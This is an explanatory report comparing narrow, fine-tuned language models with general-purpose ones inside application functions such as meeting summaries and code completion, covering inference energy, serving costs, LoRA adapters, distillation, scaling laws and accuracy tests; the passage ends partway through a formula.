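# Can narrow, task-specific models replace large general-purpose language models inside applications? Quality, cost and energy

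## Narrow models, general models and the functions built into applications

Many software products contain functions that depend on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great quantity of text to produce text in answer to a request. For example, a spreadsheet offers to repair a broken formula, a video-call service sends participants a summary of their meeting, and a help desk sorts incoming complaints by subject. In an application function like these, the software writes the request and handles the answer, and the user at most presses a button. The request usually goes to a general model, which is trained to handle any request made in words. A supplier runs the model in a data centre and charges by the amount of text. The function needs only a small part of what that model can do. A narrow model, trained or adapted for one task or a few closely related ones, might do the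 same work, but how well, at what price and with how much electricity are open questions.

Software makers care about the cost of a model because they pay it on every request. French-Owen (2026), a co-founder of the software company Segment, contrasts this in *Small Models Have Arrived* with the way consumer internet companies grew, by building sites that were cheap to run and finding revenue later. He had models assemble a daily news page for a single reader. With mid-priced models of the previous generation, each page cost about $1, or $30 a month, which was more than he thought a consumer service could charge. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap general model from OpenAI, each page cost about $0.10. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, saved money by switching to a narrow model instead. According to Bronsdon (2026), in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, it was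 spending $250,000 a month on one summarisation task before it moved the task to a smaller model that it had trained further for the purpose.

### How a language model answers a request

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters, also called weights, are the values set during training, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Small models have a few billion. Laboratories rarely publish the size of their largest models, but VentureBeat's *Alibaba's small open source Qwen3.5-9B beats OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B* repeats an estimate of about a trillion parameters. Each parameter commonly takes up two bytes of memory, so a model with 8 billion needs about 16 gigabytes for its parameters alone.

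A dense model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks and uses only some of the blocks for any one token. The parameters in use are called active parameters. Google's *Gemma 4* introduces a family of models that anyone can download, including one with 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. That model needs enough memory for all 26 billion but does roughly as much arithmetic as a small model. In June 2026, Apple described a variation in which a 20-billion-parameter model is kept in a device's flash storage and 1 to 4 billion parameters are loaded into working memory, depending on the request. The "E" in Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smallest Gemma models, stands for "effective". Google explains that the figure of 2 billion leaves out large tables that the model uses only for quick lookups.

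Inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request, has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole input in parallel, works out how the tokens relate to one another and stores the results in a key-value cache. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) explains why the two phases differ so much in energy use. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but during decode the chip spends most of its time fetching weights and cache entries from memory. A dense 8-billion-parameter model has to move its 16 gigabytes of weights again for every output token.

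Ruf and Detyniecki measured the energy used per input and output token on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, with two general models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. With inputs of about 1,000 tokens and vLLM, an optimised program for serving models, one output token took roughly 850 times as much energy as one input token. With a plainer program the ratio was only about 150 to 230, mainly because processing the input took much more energy. They ran one request at a time, which makes the gap wider than in a busy data centre, where operators use batching. The chip then processes many requests together, and one fetch of the weights serves a token in each of them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that batching does not remove the bottleneck altogether, since the chip must still fetch a separate cache for every request.

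### Size and scope

A model's size and the breadth of its training are separate properties, though discussions of "small, specialised models" tend to conflate them. Four combinations of the two matter in practice.

| Option | Present example | Parameters | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship model | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not published | Any request in words |
| Small general model | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not published | Any request in words |
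| Narrow model adapted from a general one | LFM2-2.6B-Transcript | 2.6 billion | Summaries of meeting transcripts |
| Narrow model trained from scratch | Mellum | 4 billion | Completing code in an editor |

A flagship model is the most capable and most expensive general model that a laboratory sells at a given time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and recommends the model for ambitious, open-ended technical work. Anthropic's cheapest current model costs $0.10 and $0.50, one eightieth as much, and the *Claude Haiku 5.5* page recommends it for high-volume product features such as summarisation. Small general models are also available as free downloads. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and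 answers one user fast enough to be practical, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. Some devices already include one. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets other developers use in their apps.

LFM2-2.6B-Transcript is a version of Liquid AI's general model LFM2-2.6B, narrowed for meetings. According to the company's *LFM2-2.6B* page, the general model was trained on 10 trillion tokens and supports eight languages. Liquid AI's documentation, *LFM2-2.6B-Transcript*, limits the meeting version to English, a single exchange and a set input format. Both models have the same number of parameters, so the narrower one needs as much computation to produce each token.

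That holds for further training in general, so narrowness by itself saves little. The saving comes when narrow training lets a small model do work that would otherwise need a large one. Large models can be narrowed too. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) lists an add-on that adapts a 27-billion-parameter model to coding agents, alongside a 1-billion-parameter model that Cisco adapted to cybersecurity work. A small narrow model differs from a flagship in both size and scope, so comparing only those two cannot show which difference affected the result. Separating the effects requires testing the small general model as well.

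Models also vary in how narrow they are, and a narrow model's successors can take on more tasks. JetBrains, which makes editors for programmers, built Mellum for code completion alone. Its successor, Mellum2, handles natural language as well as code, and JetBrains' *Mellum2 Goes Open Source* (2026) proposes it for summarising documents and directing requests to other models. With 12 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, Mellum2 is closer to a small general model for software work.

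### Making a narrow model

The usual method is fine-tuning. Developers train an existing model on examples of the task, each pairing an input with the desired output. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the desired outputs more probable, and the model keeps the knowledge of language it already has. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) contrasts this with retraining billions of parameters from scratch, and gives typical research uses, such as sorting social media posts or grading free-text survey answers.

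Most fine-tuning of this kind leaves the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes them and trains a small addition. For example, a weight matrix *W* with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns holds about 9.4 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to *W*. *B* has 3,072 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 3,072 columns. The model computes with *W* + *BA*, but training changes only *A* and *B*. If *r* is 32, as in the coding add-on on Raschka's list, *A* and *B* together hold 196,608 numbers, about 2 per cent as many as *W*.

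The set of added matrices is a LoRA adapter. Adapters are small, so a developer can store several and swap them over a single base model, as *Learning from Mutants* (2026) notes. One copy of a general model can then serve several narrow functions. According to the same paper, a variant called QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights, can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single chip with 48 gigabytes of memory, and a model a tenth of that size on a consumer graphics card.

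A larger model often supplies the training examples. In this technique, called distillation, the small model learns to reproduce the large one's outputs. Distillation is older than today's chatbots, and *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) names DistilBERT and MobileBERT, compact versions of an earlier language model, as widely used distilled models. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a case from a working product. The developers refined their instructions on a flagship model until it behaved as they wanted. They then replayed recorded prompts from more than 500 production batches, saved 11,600 examples and used them to train LoRA adapters for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Before that training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had produced malformed calls to the product's other software in 23 per cent of cases.

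Training from scratch is the least common route. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) explains why JetBrains took it. Many open models had licences that restricted commercial use. Models built for chat were slow and expensive to run, formatted their output inconsistently and often ignored the code below the cursor, which matters when the user is typing in the middle of a file. JetBrains made its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with a vocabulary weighted towards code. It assembled about 4 trillion tokens of permissively licensed code and some encyclopedia text. It split half of the files into a beginning, a middle and an end, and put the middle last so that the model learned to fill gaps. Training took about 14 days on 256 NVIDIA H100 chips, or some 86,000 chip-hours, whereas Belcak and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a small model takes a few chip-hours.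 This produced a base model, which JetBrains then had to fine-tune on whole functions and loop bodies, the pieces of code that people ask an editor to complete.

### Converting an existing function

A software maker usually already has the function running on a general model, and every call produces an example of the task. Belcak and colleagues use these examples in a six-step procedure for switching from a general model to small ones. Their work is a position paper in favour of small models, and NVIDIA hosts it with a note that the views are the authors' own. They wrote the procedure for agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, but it applies equally to a single function.

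1. **Log the calls.** The software records each prompt and response, the contents of any calls to other tools and, if useful, the response time. It leaves out direct conversation with the user. The logs should be encrypted, anonymous and open to few people.
2. **Clean the data.** Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are enough as a rule of thumb. Developers remove personal, medical and other sensitive details, and may paraphrase whole documents to disguise names and figures.
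3. **Group the calls into tasks.** A clustering program finds requests that resemble one another, such as extracting data or summarising one type of document. Each cluster is a candidate for a narrow model.
4. **Choose a base model.** The criteria include its general abilities, its scores on relevant tests, its licence and the memory it needs.
5. **Fine-tune.** Developers train the chosen model on the examples for its task, with LoRA or by adjusting all the weights, and sometimes by distillation from the large model.
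6. **Repeat.** They retrain from time to time on new data, as use of the product changes.

The list has no step for deciding whether the new model is good enough to take over. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* adds one. Its developers ran the large model a second time on its own recorded prompts and measured how often it agreed with itself. A small model that departs from the large one no more than the large one departs from itself has, for practical purposes, copied it. The method does not test whether the large model was right, so it cannot detect errors that the two share. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey with a shorter version of the procedure, is also more cautious about the handover. In its version, developers replace the calls gradually and return a request to the large model when the small one is uncertain or keeps breaking the rules.

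Confidentiality is harder to overcome. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure works only if the developer is allowed to keep the data. A company that wants a private, local model for its board meetings is unlikely to let anyone collect 10,000 transcripts of those meetings.

### What a function asks of its model

The answer from an application function often goes to other software that requires one exact format. If a program needs a table of values, an unexpected heading or stray apology that a person could ignore may make it fail. Belcak and colleagues therefore argue that a model trained on a single format is preferable to one that handles many. The input also repeats the same structure. Liquid AI's meeting model takes a title, date, time, duration and list of participants, followed by the transcript with each speaker's name marked. Liquid AI's *The Future of Meeting Summarization*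 provides six ready-made requests, including an executive summary, a list of decisions and a list of action items.

Time limits vary with the function. Nobody minds waiting half a minute for a meeting summary, but JetBrains wanted 90 per cent of code completions to arrive within 500 milliseconds, because a suggestion is useless once the programmer has typed past it. Airbnb allows 200 milliseconds to check what a user writes for breaches of its payment rules before publishing it, and does this thousands of times a minute. Gibson and Elmalaha report in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* that two leading general models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, typically took about 900 milliseconds. Airbnb also wanted a score, so that it could decide how many false alarms to accept, but those models returned only a verdict.

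Running a model on the user's own machine helps protect privacy, because the text need not travel to a supplier. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) notes that running locally does not guarantee privacy by itself, as logs, unprotected disks and usage reporting can all leak data. The model also need not be narrow, since a small general model can run on the same laptop.

How far these demands favour a narrow model depends on how closed the function is. "Repair this formula" is closed because the input is one formula and its surroundings, the output is another formula, and the software can test whether it calculates. Developers can collect thousands of examples that resemble what users will send next. "Analyse this workbook" is open. The workbook may hold a hospital's rota or a company's debts, the user has not said what matters in it, and a good answer may depend on noticing that two columns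 use different currencies. No set of past examples covers that, so the function needs the breadth that developers pay for in a general model. Many open functions do contain closed steps, such as finding the header row or writing a formula once the model has settled on the analysis, and Belcak and colleagues base much of their case on breaking work up in this way. Gibson and Elmalaha advise keeping a general model for tasks that change from week to week.

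### One meeting as a unit of account

Meeting summaries fall between the two. The format is fixed and the type of input repeats, but people may discuss anything, and the model has to pick out what was important. Meeting summaries are also convenient for comparing price and energy. The standard case here is one meeting with a transcript of 10,000 input tokens and a summary of 500 output tokens. Liquid AI equates 10,000 tokens with a meeting of about 60 minutes. That is about 7,500 words of talk, and the summary is about 375 words.

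At Anthropic's list prices, Claude Fable 5.2, the flagship, would cost 8 cents for the transcript and 2 cents for the summary. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small general model, would cost an eighth of a cent for both. A thousand meetings would therefore cost $100 with Fable and $1.25 with Haiku, provided that neither model generates extra output tokens for reasoning before it answers. A narrow model's cost should be compared with both figures.

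Price is a poor guide to energy use, however. The transcript accounts for four fifths of either bill, but at the ratios Ruf and Detyniecki measured for single requests on vLLM, generating the 500-token summary would use more than 97 per cent of the chip's energy. Batching would lower that share by an amount that depends on how many other requests the chip is serving.

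## What theory predicts about size, scope and cost

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the products. To read or write one token, the model uses each active parameter once, for one multiplication and one addition. The work is therefore about two operations per active parameter per token. The standard meeting has 10,500 tokens, counting transcript and summary together, so

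operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × 10,500

| Active parameters | Operations per meeting | Time for the arithmetic alone on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.02 seconds |
| 8 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.24 seconds |
| 100 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3 seconds |

The times above use the assumption in Erdil (2025), *Inference economics of language models*, that an H100 sustains 70 per cent of its rated 10¹⁵ operations per second. The 100 billion is a round figure for a large model.

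The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. This omission hardly matters for short inputs, but it does for a transcript, especially with a small model, because the number of weights grows with the square of a model's width while the work of attention grows only in proportion to the width. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) counts the steps for Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model. At the end of a 16,000-token text, the weights required 1.72 billion multiply-and-add steps per token and attention another 1.88 billion. By the paper's formula, attention would add about a third to that model's work on the standard meeting.

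### Memory traffic and batching

Arithmetic sets a minimum, and a chip serving one user comes nowhere near it while writing output. Erdil's simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short inputs, shows why. Let *N* be the number of parameters, *p* the bytes each one occupies, *M* the bytes the chip can fetch from memory per second, *C* the operations it can perform per second and *b* the number of requests in the batch. One decoding step gives every request in the batch one more token. Fetching and arithmetic overlap, so the step takes as long as the slower of them:

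time per step = the larger of *pN*/*M* and 2*Nb*/*C*

On Erdil's assumptions, an H100 can read about 2.5 terabytes per second from memory, so fetching the 16 gigabytes of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model takes 6.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.023 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip takes about a quarter of a second to read the 10,000-token transcript and about 3.2 seconds to write the 500-token summary.

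As the batch grows, the fetching time stays the same and the arithmetic time increases. The two are equal when *b* = *pC*/2*M*, which is about 280 requests on these figures. Up to that point, each extra request adds almost no time. The formula doesn't include *N*, so a small model needs just as many simultaneous requests as a large one to use the chip well. A small model also finishes requests faster, so it takes more traffic to keep that many in progress.

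Long inputs weaken the effect, because each request needs its own key-value cache. Erdil calculates this for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. With 100,000-token inputs, the caches account for more traffic than the weights once the batch exceeds seven requests. With 10,000-token transcripts, the crossover is at about 68 requests, based on the same figures.

Batching also makes each user wait longer. Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran Qwen3-1.7B on an NVIDIA B300, a newer data-centre chip, with prompts of 15,000 tokens. Going from one user to sixteen raised total output from 445 to 2,346 tokens per second and cut the energy per token by about two thirds, but each user waited three times as long between tokens. They attribute more than a millisecond of the delay on every token to software and chip overheads that do not shrink with the model. Their start-up, Exstill,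 has an interest in this finding because it is designing a chip to remove those overheads, but the measurements come from a standard serving program.

Shrinking a model also increases its speed by a smaller factor than it reduces its size. When a supplier spreads a dense model over many chips to make it faster, communication between the chips limits the gain. Erdil's rule of thumb is that attainable speed varies with 1/√*N*, so a model a hundredth of the size runs about ten times as fast.

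### Total size and running cost

The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 uses only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. It therefore performs 7.6 billion operations per token, less than half as many as a dense 8-billion-parameter model. A general model can thus be three times as large as a narrow one and still do less arithmetic per token.

The saving in memory traffic, however, shrinks as the batch grows. Suppose that a model uses one in 32 of its expert blocks for each token, and that different requests call on different blocks at random. A single request fetches one block in 32. By Erdil's formula, a batch of 32 requests fetches 64 per cent of the blocks on average, and a batch of 100 fetches 96 per cent. A busy server therefore reads nearly the whole model at every step, but does only the arithmetic of the active part. It needs a much bigger batch before arithmetic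 becomes the limit. For the Gemma model, that means nearly 2,000 requests instead of 280. Mixture-of-experts models are thus cheapest for suppliers that handle a great many requests, and a company running one for a single function would benefit much less.

### Utilisation

A machine costs the same per hour whether it is busy or not. The cost of a token is

cost per token = machine cost per hour ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

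Erdil calculates that seven H100s, rented at $2 an hour each, could serve a large shared model, Llama 3 70B, to 136 users at once at 107 tokens per second per user. That is 52 million output tokens per hour in total. For a small model, suppose that one H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model produces 10,000 tokens per second, the rate that the formula for short inputs gives for a batch of about 65.

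| Model and machine | Cost per hour | Output tokens per hour at full load | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, seven chips | $14 | 52 million | 60% | $0.45 |
| 8 billion parameters, one chip | $2 | 36 million | 60% | $0.09 |
| 8 billion parameters, one chip | $2 | 36 million | 5% | $1.11 |

At equal utilisation, the small model costs a fifth as much as the large one. On a nearly idle machine, it costs two and a half times as much. The machine has to be busy more than about 12 per cent of the time for the small model to be cheaper.

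Five per cent is a plausible figure for a single function. Without batching, a company with 500 meetings a day would need about 3.5 seconds of chip time for each, or half an hour in total. If it kept an H100 running all day for $48, it would pay 9.6 cents per meeting, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 at list price and 77 times as much as Claude Haiku 5.5. Renting the chip for one hour each evening would cut the cost to 0.4 cents per meeting, if staff could wait until the next day for their summaries. A laboratory selling a general model can keep its machines busy more easily, because it has customers in many time zones with many kinds of work. A model that runs on the user's own laptop avoids the problem, because the user has already paid for the machine.

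### Many narrow models on one base

LoRA adapters offer another way round it. A developer can merge an adapter into the base model by adding *BA* to *W* once and for all. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the base, but every function then needs a full copy of the weights and its own batch. The alternative is to keep the two apart. For an input *x*,

(*W* + *BA*)*x* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

*Wx* takes most of the computation and is the same for every function, so the chip can compute it for all requests in one batch. It then adds the small correction *B*(*Ax*) to each result, using the adapter for that request. As *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) sets out, *n* functions require storing one base model and *n* adapters instead of *n* full models. With an 8-billion-parameter model and adapters each 2 per cent of its size, 25 functions need 24 gigabytes instead of 400.

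Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, built a server on this principle. It stores all the adapters in the computer's ordinary memory and copies to the chip only those the current batch needs. They tested it with artificial traffic on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and one A100. The server completed 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Running a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter completed 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory at 100. With only one adapter, merging was faster. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, developed a similar system at the same time and reported 12 times the throughput of existing servers, with 2 milliseconds of added delay per token. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that served 25 fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from one A100.

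In practice, the correction takes extra computation and memory. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that both are still substantial when a system handles many adapters at once. Their program drops a request's adapter partway through the answer and lets the base model finish alone. This raised throughput to as much as three times that of vLLM's own adapter serving, but lowered accuracy by a relative 2.9 per cent on average.

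Shared serving solves the problem of idle machines only for functions that use the same base model, and only if someone gathers enough of them in one place. Demand is uneven. At one company described in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), five adapters out of more than a thousand received over 70 per cent of the traffic, so most of the others could never have justified a dedicated machine. A narrow model trained from scratch, like JetBrains' Mellum, can't be pooled this way because it has no base model in common with the others. An adapter also costs at least as much per token to serve as the general model underneath it, so it is worth using only if its answers are better or shorter.

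### What scaling laws imply for a narrow task

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the usual law as

loss = *E* + (*a*/*N*ᵅ + *c*/*D*ᵝ)ᵞ

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to many training runs. Each further increase in size or data brings a smaller improvement, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

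The constants depend on the kind of text. Meeting minutes in a fixed format are more predictable than the whole internet, so a small model might come close to the minimum on them but stay far from it on general text. This is the theoretical case for narrow models. *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2024) argues that because a small model cannot fit everything, it should use its limited capacity on one domain.

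Researchers at Apple tested the idea with models of 126 million and 771 million parameters on nine kinds of text, including legal documents, medical abstracts and film subtitles. They reported the results as perplexity, a form of loss. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Model | No domain text | 1 million tokens of domain text | 8 million | 64 million |
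|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on domain text only | – | 227.1 | 45.6 | 17.6 |
| Small, trained on general text first | 33.0 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 |
| Large, trained on general text first | 28.1 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

Fine-tuning on a million tokens of domain text, equivalent to about 95 standard meetings, cut the small model's perplexity from 33.0 to 18.2. The large model without fine-tuning scored 28.1, so scope mattered more than size here. But fine-tuning improved the large model too, and it beat the small one whenever both were fine-tuned on the same amount of data. With 64 million tokens, the small model did slightly better than the large one did with 8 million. Both models are tiny by current standards, one only six times as large as the other, and Grangier and colleagues did not test whether lower perplexity improved performance on any task.

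The top row shows how much a narrow model gains from broad training. Trained on domain text alone, the small model needed 64 million tokens to roughly match what the pretrained one achieved with 1 million. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had described this effect in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). General pretraining works as if it multiplied the task data, and when task data are scarce, the amount it contributes follows a power law in model size and task dataset size. They also found that models trained from scratch on a small dataset eventually stop improving as they get larger, whereas pretrained ones continue to improve, though more slowly. For a function with a few thousand examples, this is a strong reason to adapt a general model.

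Pretraining has a limit too. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fits a law that can be used to estimate how much pretraining on unlimited general text could help with a given task. Any further improvement has to come from examples of the task. A model probably has to learn a company's abbreviations and its unwritten rules about what belongs in the minutes from such examples.

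Broad training may also be necessary because networks must learn some skills before others, however much data they have. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to say whether the number of ones among 16 chosen bits was odd or even. When the training data also included four easier exercises, each covering 4 of the 16 bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task. None of the 40 trained on the full task alone learned it, even after 2 billion examples. The networks apparently had to learn the parts first. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

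They also tried to make a narrow model from a general one by removing parts of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and retraining the rest on Python code. For a given final size and amount of data, this worked much better than training a new model, with or without a teacher model. Yet after retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. The knowledge needed for one task is evidently spread through the network, so a developer cannot simply extract the part that handles a task such as editing spreadsheets.

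### What distillation can add

Busbridge and colleagues fitted a law for distillation from experiments with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The student's loss depends on its own size, the amount of text it learns from and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size matters only because it affects the teacher's loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, after which the student gets worse because it can no longer imitate the teacher. The best large model may therefore not be the best teacher for a very small one.

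According to their law, distillation also beats ordinary training if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough data and computation, ordinary training does as well as distillation. An application function usually meets both conditions, since examples are limited and someone else has paid to train the flagship model. When Grangier and colleagues included the teacher's training in the project's budget, distillation brought little benefit.

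The law may not apply directly to application functions. Busbridge and colleagues studied student models learning general English from a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A developer who distils from a commercial model typically has only the text of its answers, and wants the student to learn a single task.

The number of functions also affects which method is worth using. Grangier and colleagues calculate the total training compute for *n* tasks as the compute for general training plus *n* times the compute for specialising. Their best small models were trained on general text resampled to resemble the target domain. With a million tokens of domain text, these models outperformed the larger one. But each domain needed a new training run of up to 130 chip-hours, whereas fine-tuning an existing small model on that much text took about a minute. For 50 functions, resampling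 would therefore take up to 6,500 chip-hours, while fine-tuning would take less than one once the shared base model exists.

### What narrowness saves by itself

At a given size, narrow training can reduce the number of tokens a model handles and, to a lesser extent, the computation per token. The largest effect is likely to be on output, because output tokens are so expensive. A model trained to sort complaints can return one label, where a general model might write a sentence or first reason for several hundred tokens. Narrow training can save less on a meeting summary, because the reader wants all 375 words. But a general model that reasoned for 2,000 tokens before writing the summary would still produce five times as much output as a narrow model that started writing immediately.

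Fine-tuned models can also use shorter prompts, because they have already learned the instructions and perhaps examples that a general model needs with every request. If the instructions take 1,500 tokens, leaving them out reduces the input by 13 per cent for a meeting and by 88 per cent for a formula repair with 200 tokens of other input. Suppliers of general models can achieve much of the same saving by storing and reusing the key-value cache for a fixed set of instructions.

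A smaller vocabulary reduces the work in the last layer, which computes a score for every token the model might write next. In a model 2,048 numbers wide, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens requires 307 million weights in that layer. Cutting the vocabulary to 30,000 tokens reduces this to 61 million, which saves about 14 per cent of the parameters in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In a much larger model the difference would be negligible. A vocabulary fitted to the subject can also divide the same text into fewer tokens, but changing the vocabulary generally requires extensive retraining.

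### The argument for small models, and the objections

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* makes the best-known case for replacement. Belcak and colleagues claim that small models are powerful enough for most of the calls that agents make, better suited to those calls and necessarily cheaper. Their examples of powerful small models include Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters and equalled models of 30 billion on common-sense reasoning and code while running about 15 times as fast. Another is Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, which did better than GPT-4o at calling software tools. Several of the comparisons are between a new small model and an older large one. Most concern models with general training, so the evidence supports small general models at least as strongly as narrow ones.

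Belcak and colleagues argue that small models suit agents because developers already use long prompts to confine a general model to a small part of its abilities. A small model fine-tuned for those prompts should be enough, and developers can change its behaviour overnight. An agent can also call several models, so a large one can still do the planning while small ones carry out the steps.

One objection they address is that a large model will always do better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because it understands language and the world better. They reply that scaling-law studies keep the model's design fixed, while small models benefit from designs of their own, and that those studies leave out fine-tuning. They add that it is practical to let small models reason for longer, and that agents break problems into steps too simple to need deep understanding.

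The reply about fine-tuning is mistaken as it stands. Hernandez and colleagues studied fine-tuning, and Belcak and colleagues cite their work. In Grangier and colleagues' results, the larger model was still ahead after both were fine-tuned. Longer reasoning also reduces the saving, and a model that costs a tenth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens saves nothing on output. This leaves a more modest claim, that a small model can be reliable enough for a particular function even if a large one would be more reliable. Scaling laws cannot settle this claim, because they predict average loss and a function needs correct answers. Settling it requires accuracy tests on the task itself.

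The other main objection is that centralised serving is cheaper. A specialised model is harder to keep in constant use than a general one, and its operator must pay for infrastructure and maintenance staff. Belcak and colleagues answer that better scheduling software lets operators use machines more flexibly and that set-up costs are falling. But they call the objection valid, say that the economics depend heavily on the case, and concede that "the jury is still out". Their replies are weak because large suppliers also benefit from better scheduling. Serving many adapters on a shared base model is a stronger answer, though it is also a form of centralisation. Belcak and colleagues promised to publish the critiques they received, but NVIDIA's page for them contains only one exchange, a friendly one from July 2025, and a notice about a backlog.

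"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" is most often quoted for its claim that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and arithmetic than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper cites a survey, a Microsoft explainer and two web articles for this range, and reports no measurements of its own. The range is about right for arithmetic in dense models, which grows roughly in proportion to size, since the larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters. For latency, Erdil's square-root rule gives a ratio of only 3 to 5. Erdil also quotes one supplier's 2024 prices, which were 4.5 times as high for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as for an 8-billion-parameter one. Total size is the wrong basis for calculating these ratios for a mixture-of-experts model, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

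Belcak and colleagues also estimate the share of calls that small specialised models could take over in three open-source agents: 60 per cent in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with a separate role for each stage of the work; 40 per cent in Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70 per cent in Cradle, which operates other programs by looking at screenshots. They based these figures on the kinds of call each agent makes. In MetaGPT, for instance, they judged small models suitable for routine code and template-based documents, but thought system design and debugging would still need a large model at first. They did not test the estimates by replacing any calls.

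Even if the estimates of replaceable calls are correct, the savings depend on how many tokens those calls use. If small models took over 60 per cent of MetaGPT's calls at a tenth of the price, and all calls were equally long, the bill would fall by 54 per cent. If those calls were short and routine, and made up only 30 per cent of spending, the bill would fall by 27 per cent.

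## Controlled comparisons of accuracy across language tasks

Few published accuracy tests separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of fine-tuning it for one task. Most compare a small fine-tuned model with a large general one, without also testing the small model before fine-tuning or the large model after fine-tuning. The results also depend on how well the researchers prompted the general model, how recent that model was, and how closely the test resembled the narrow model's training examples.

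### Small general models without narrow training

*Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 open general models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper reports no fine-tuning for the tasks, so its results concern only model size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

| Task | Test items | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 14 billion | 72 billion |
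|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review favourable? | 1,000 | 92 | 89 | 86 | 89 |
| Easy school science questions | 2,376 | 63 | 88 | 92 | 94 |
| Choosing a plausible ending | 10,042 | 39 | 55 | 64 | 68 |
| Questions about a passage, some unanswerable | 11,873 | 30 | 72 | 77 | 80 |
| Grade-school arithmetic problems | 1,319 | 38 | 70 | 81 | 81 |

The smallest model did best on film reviews. On every other task, accuracy improved greatly between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and less beyond that. A model's age also mattered. Qwen3-4B solved 80 per cent of the arithmetic problems, about as many as the 72-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, Qwen2.5. The older Llama-2-70B solved 53 per cent, fewer than a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

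Cao and colleagues also combine accuracy and running cost in one number, the Performance-Efficiency Ratio:

PER = (accuracy × throughput × memory × latency)^¼

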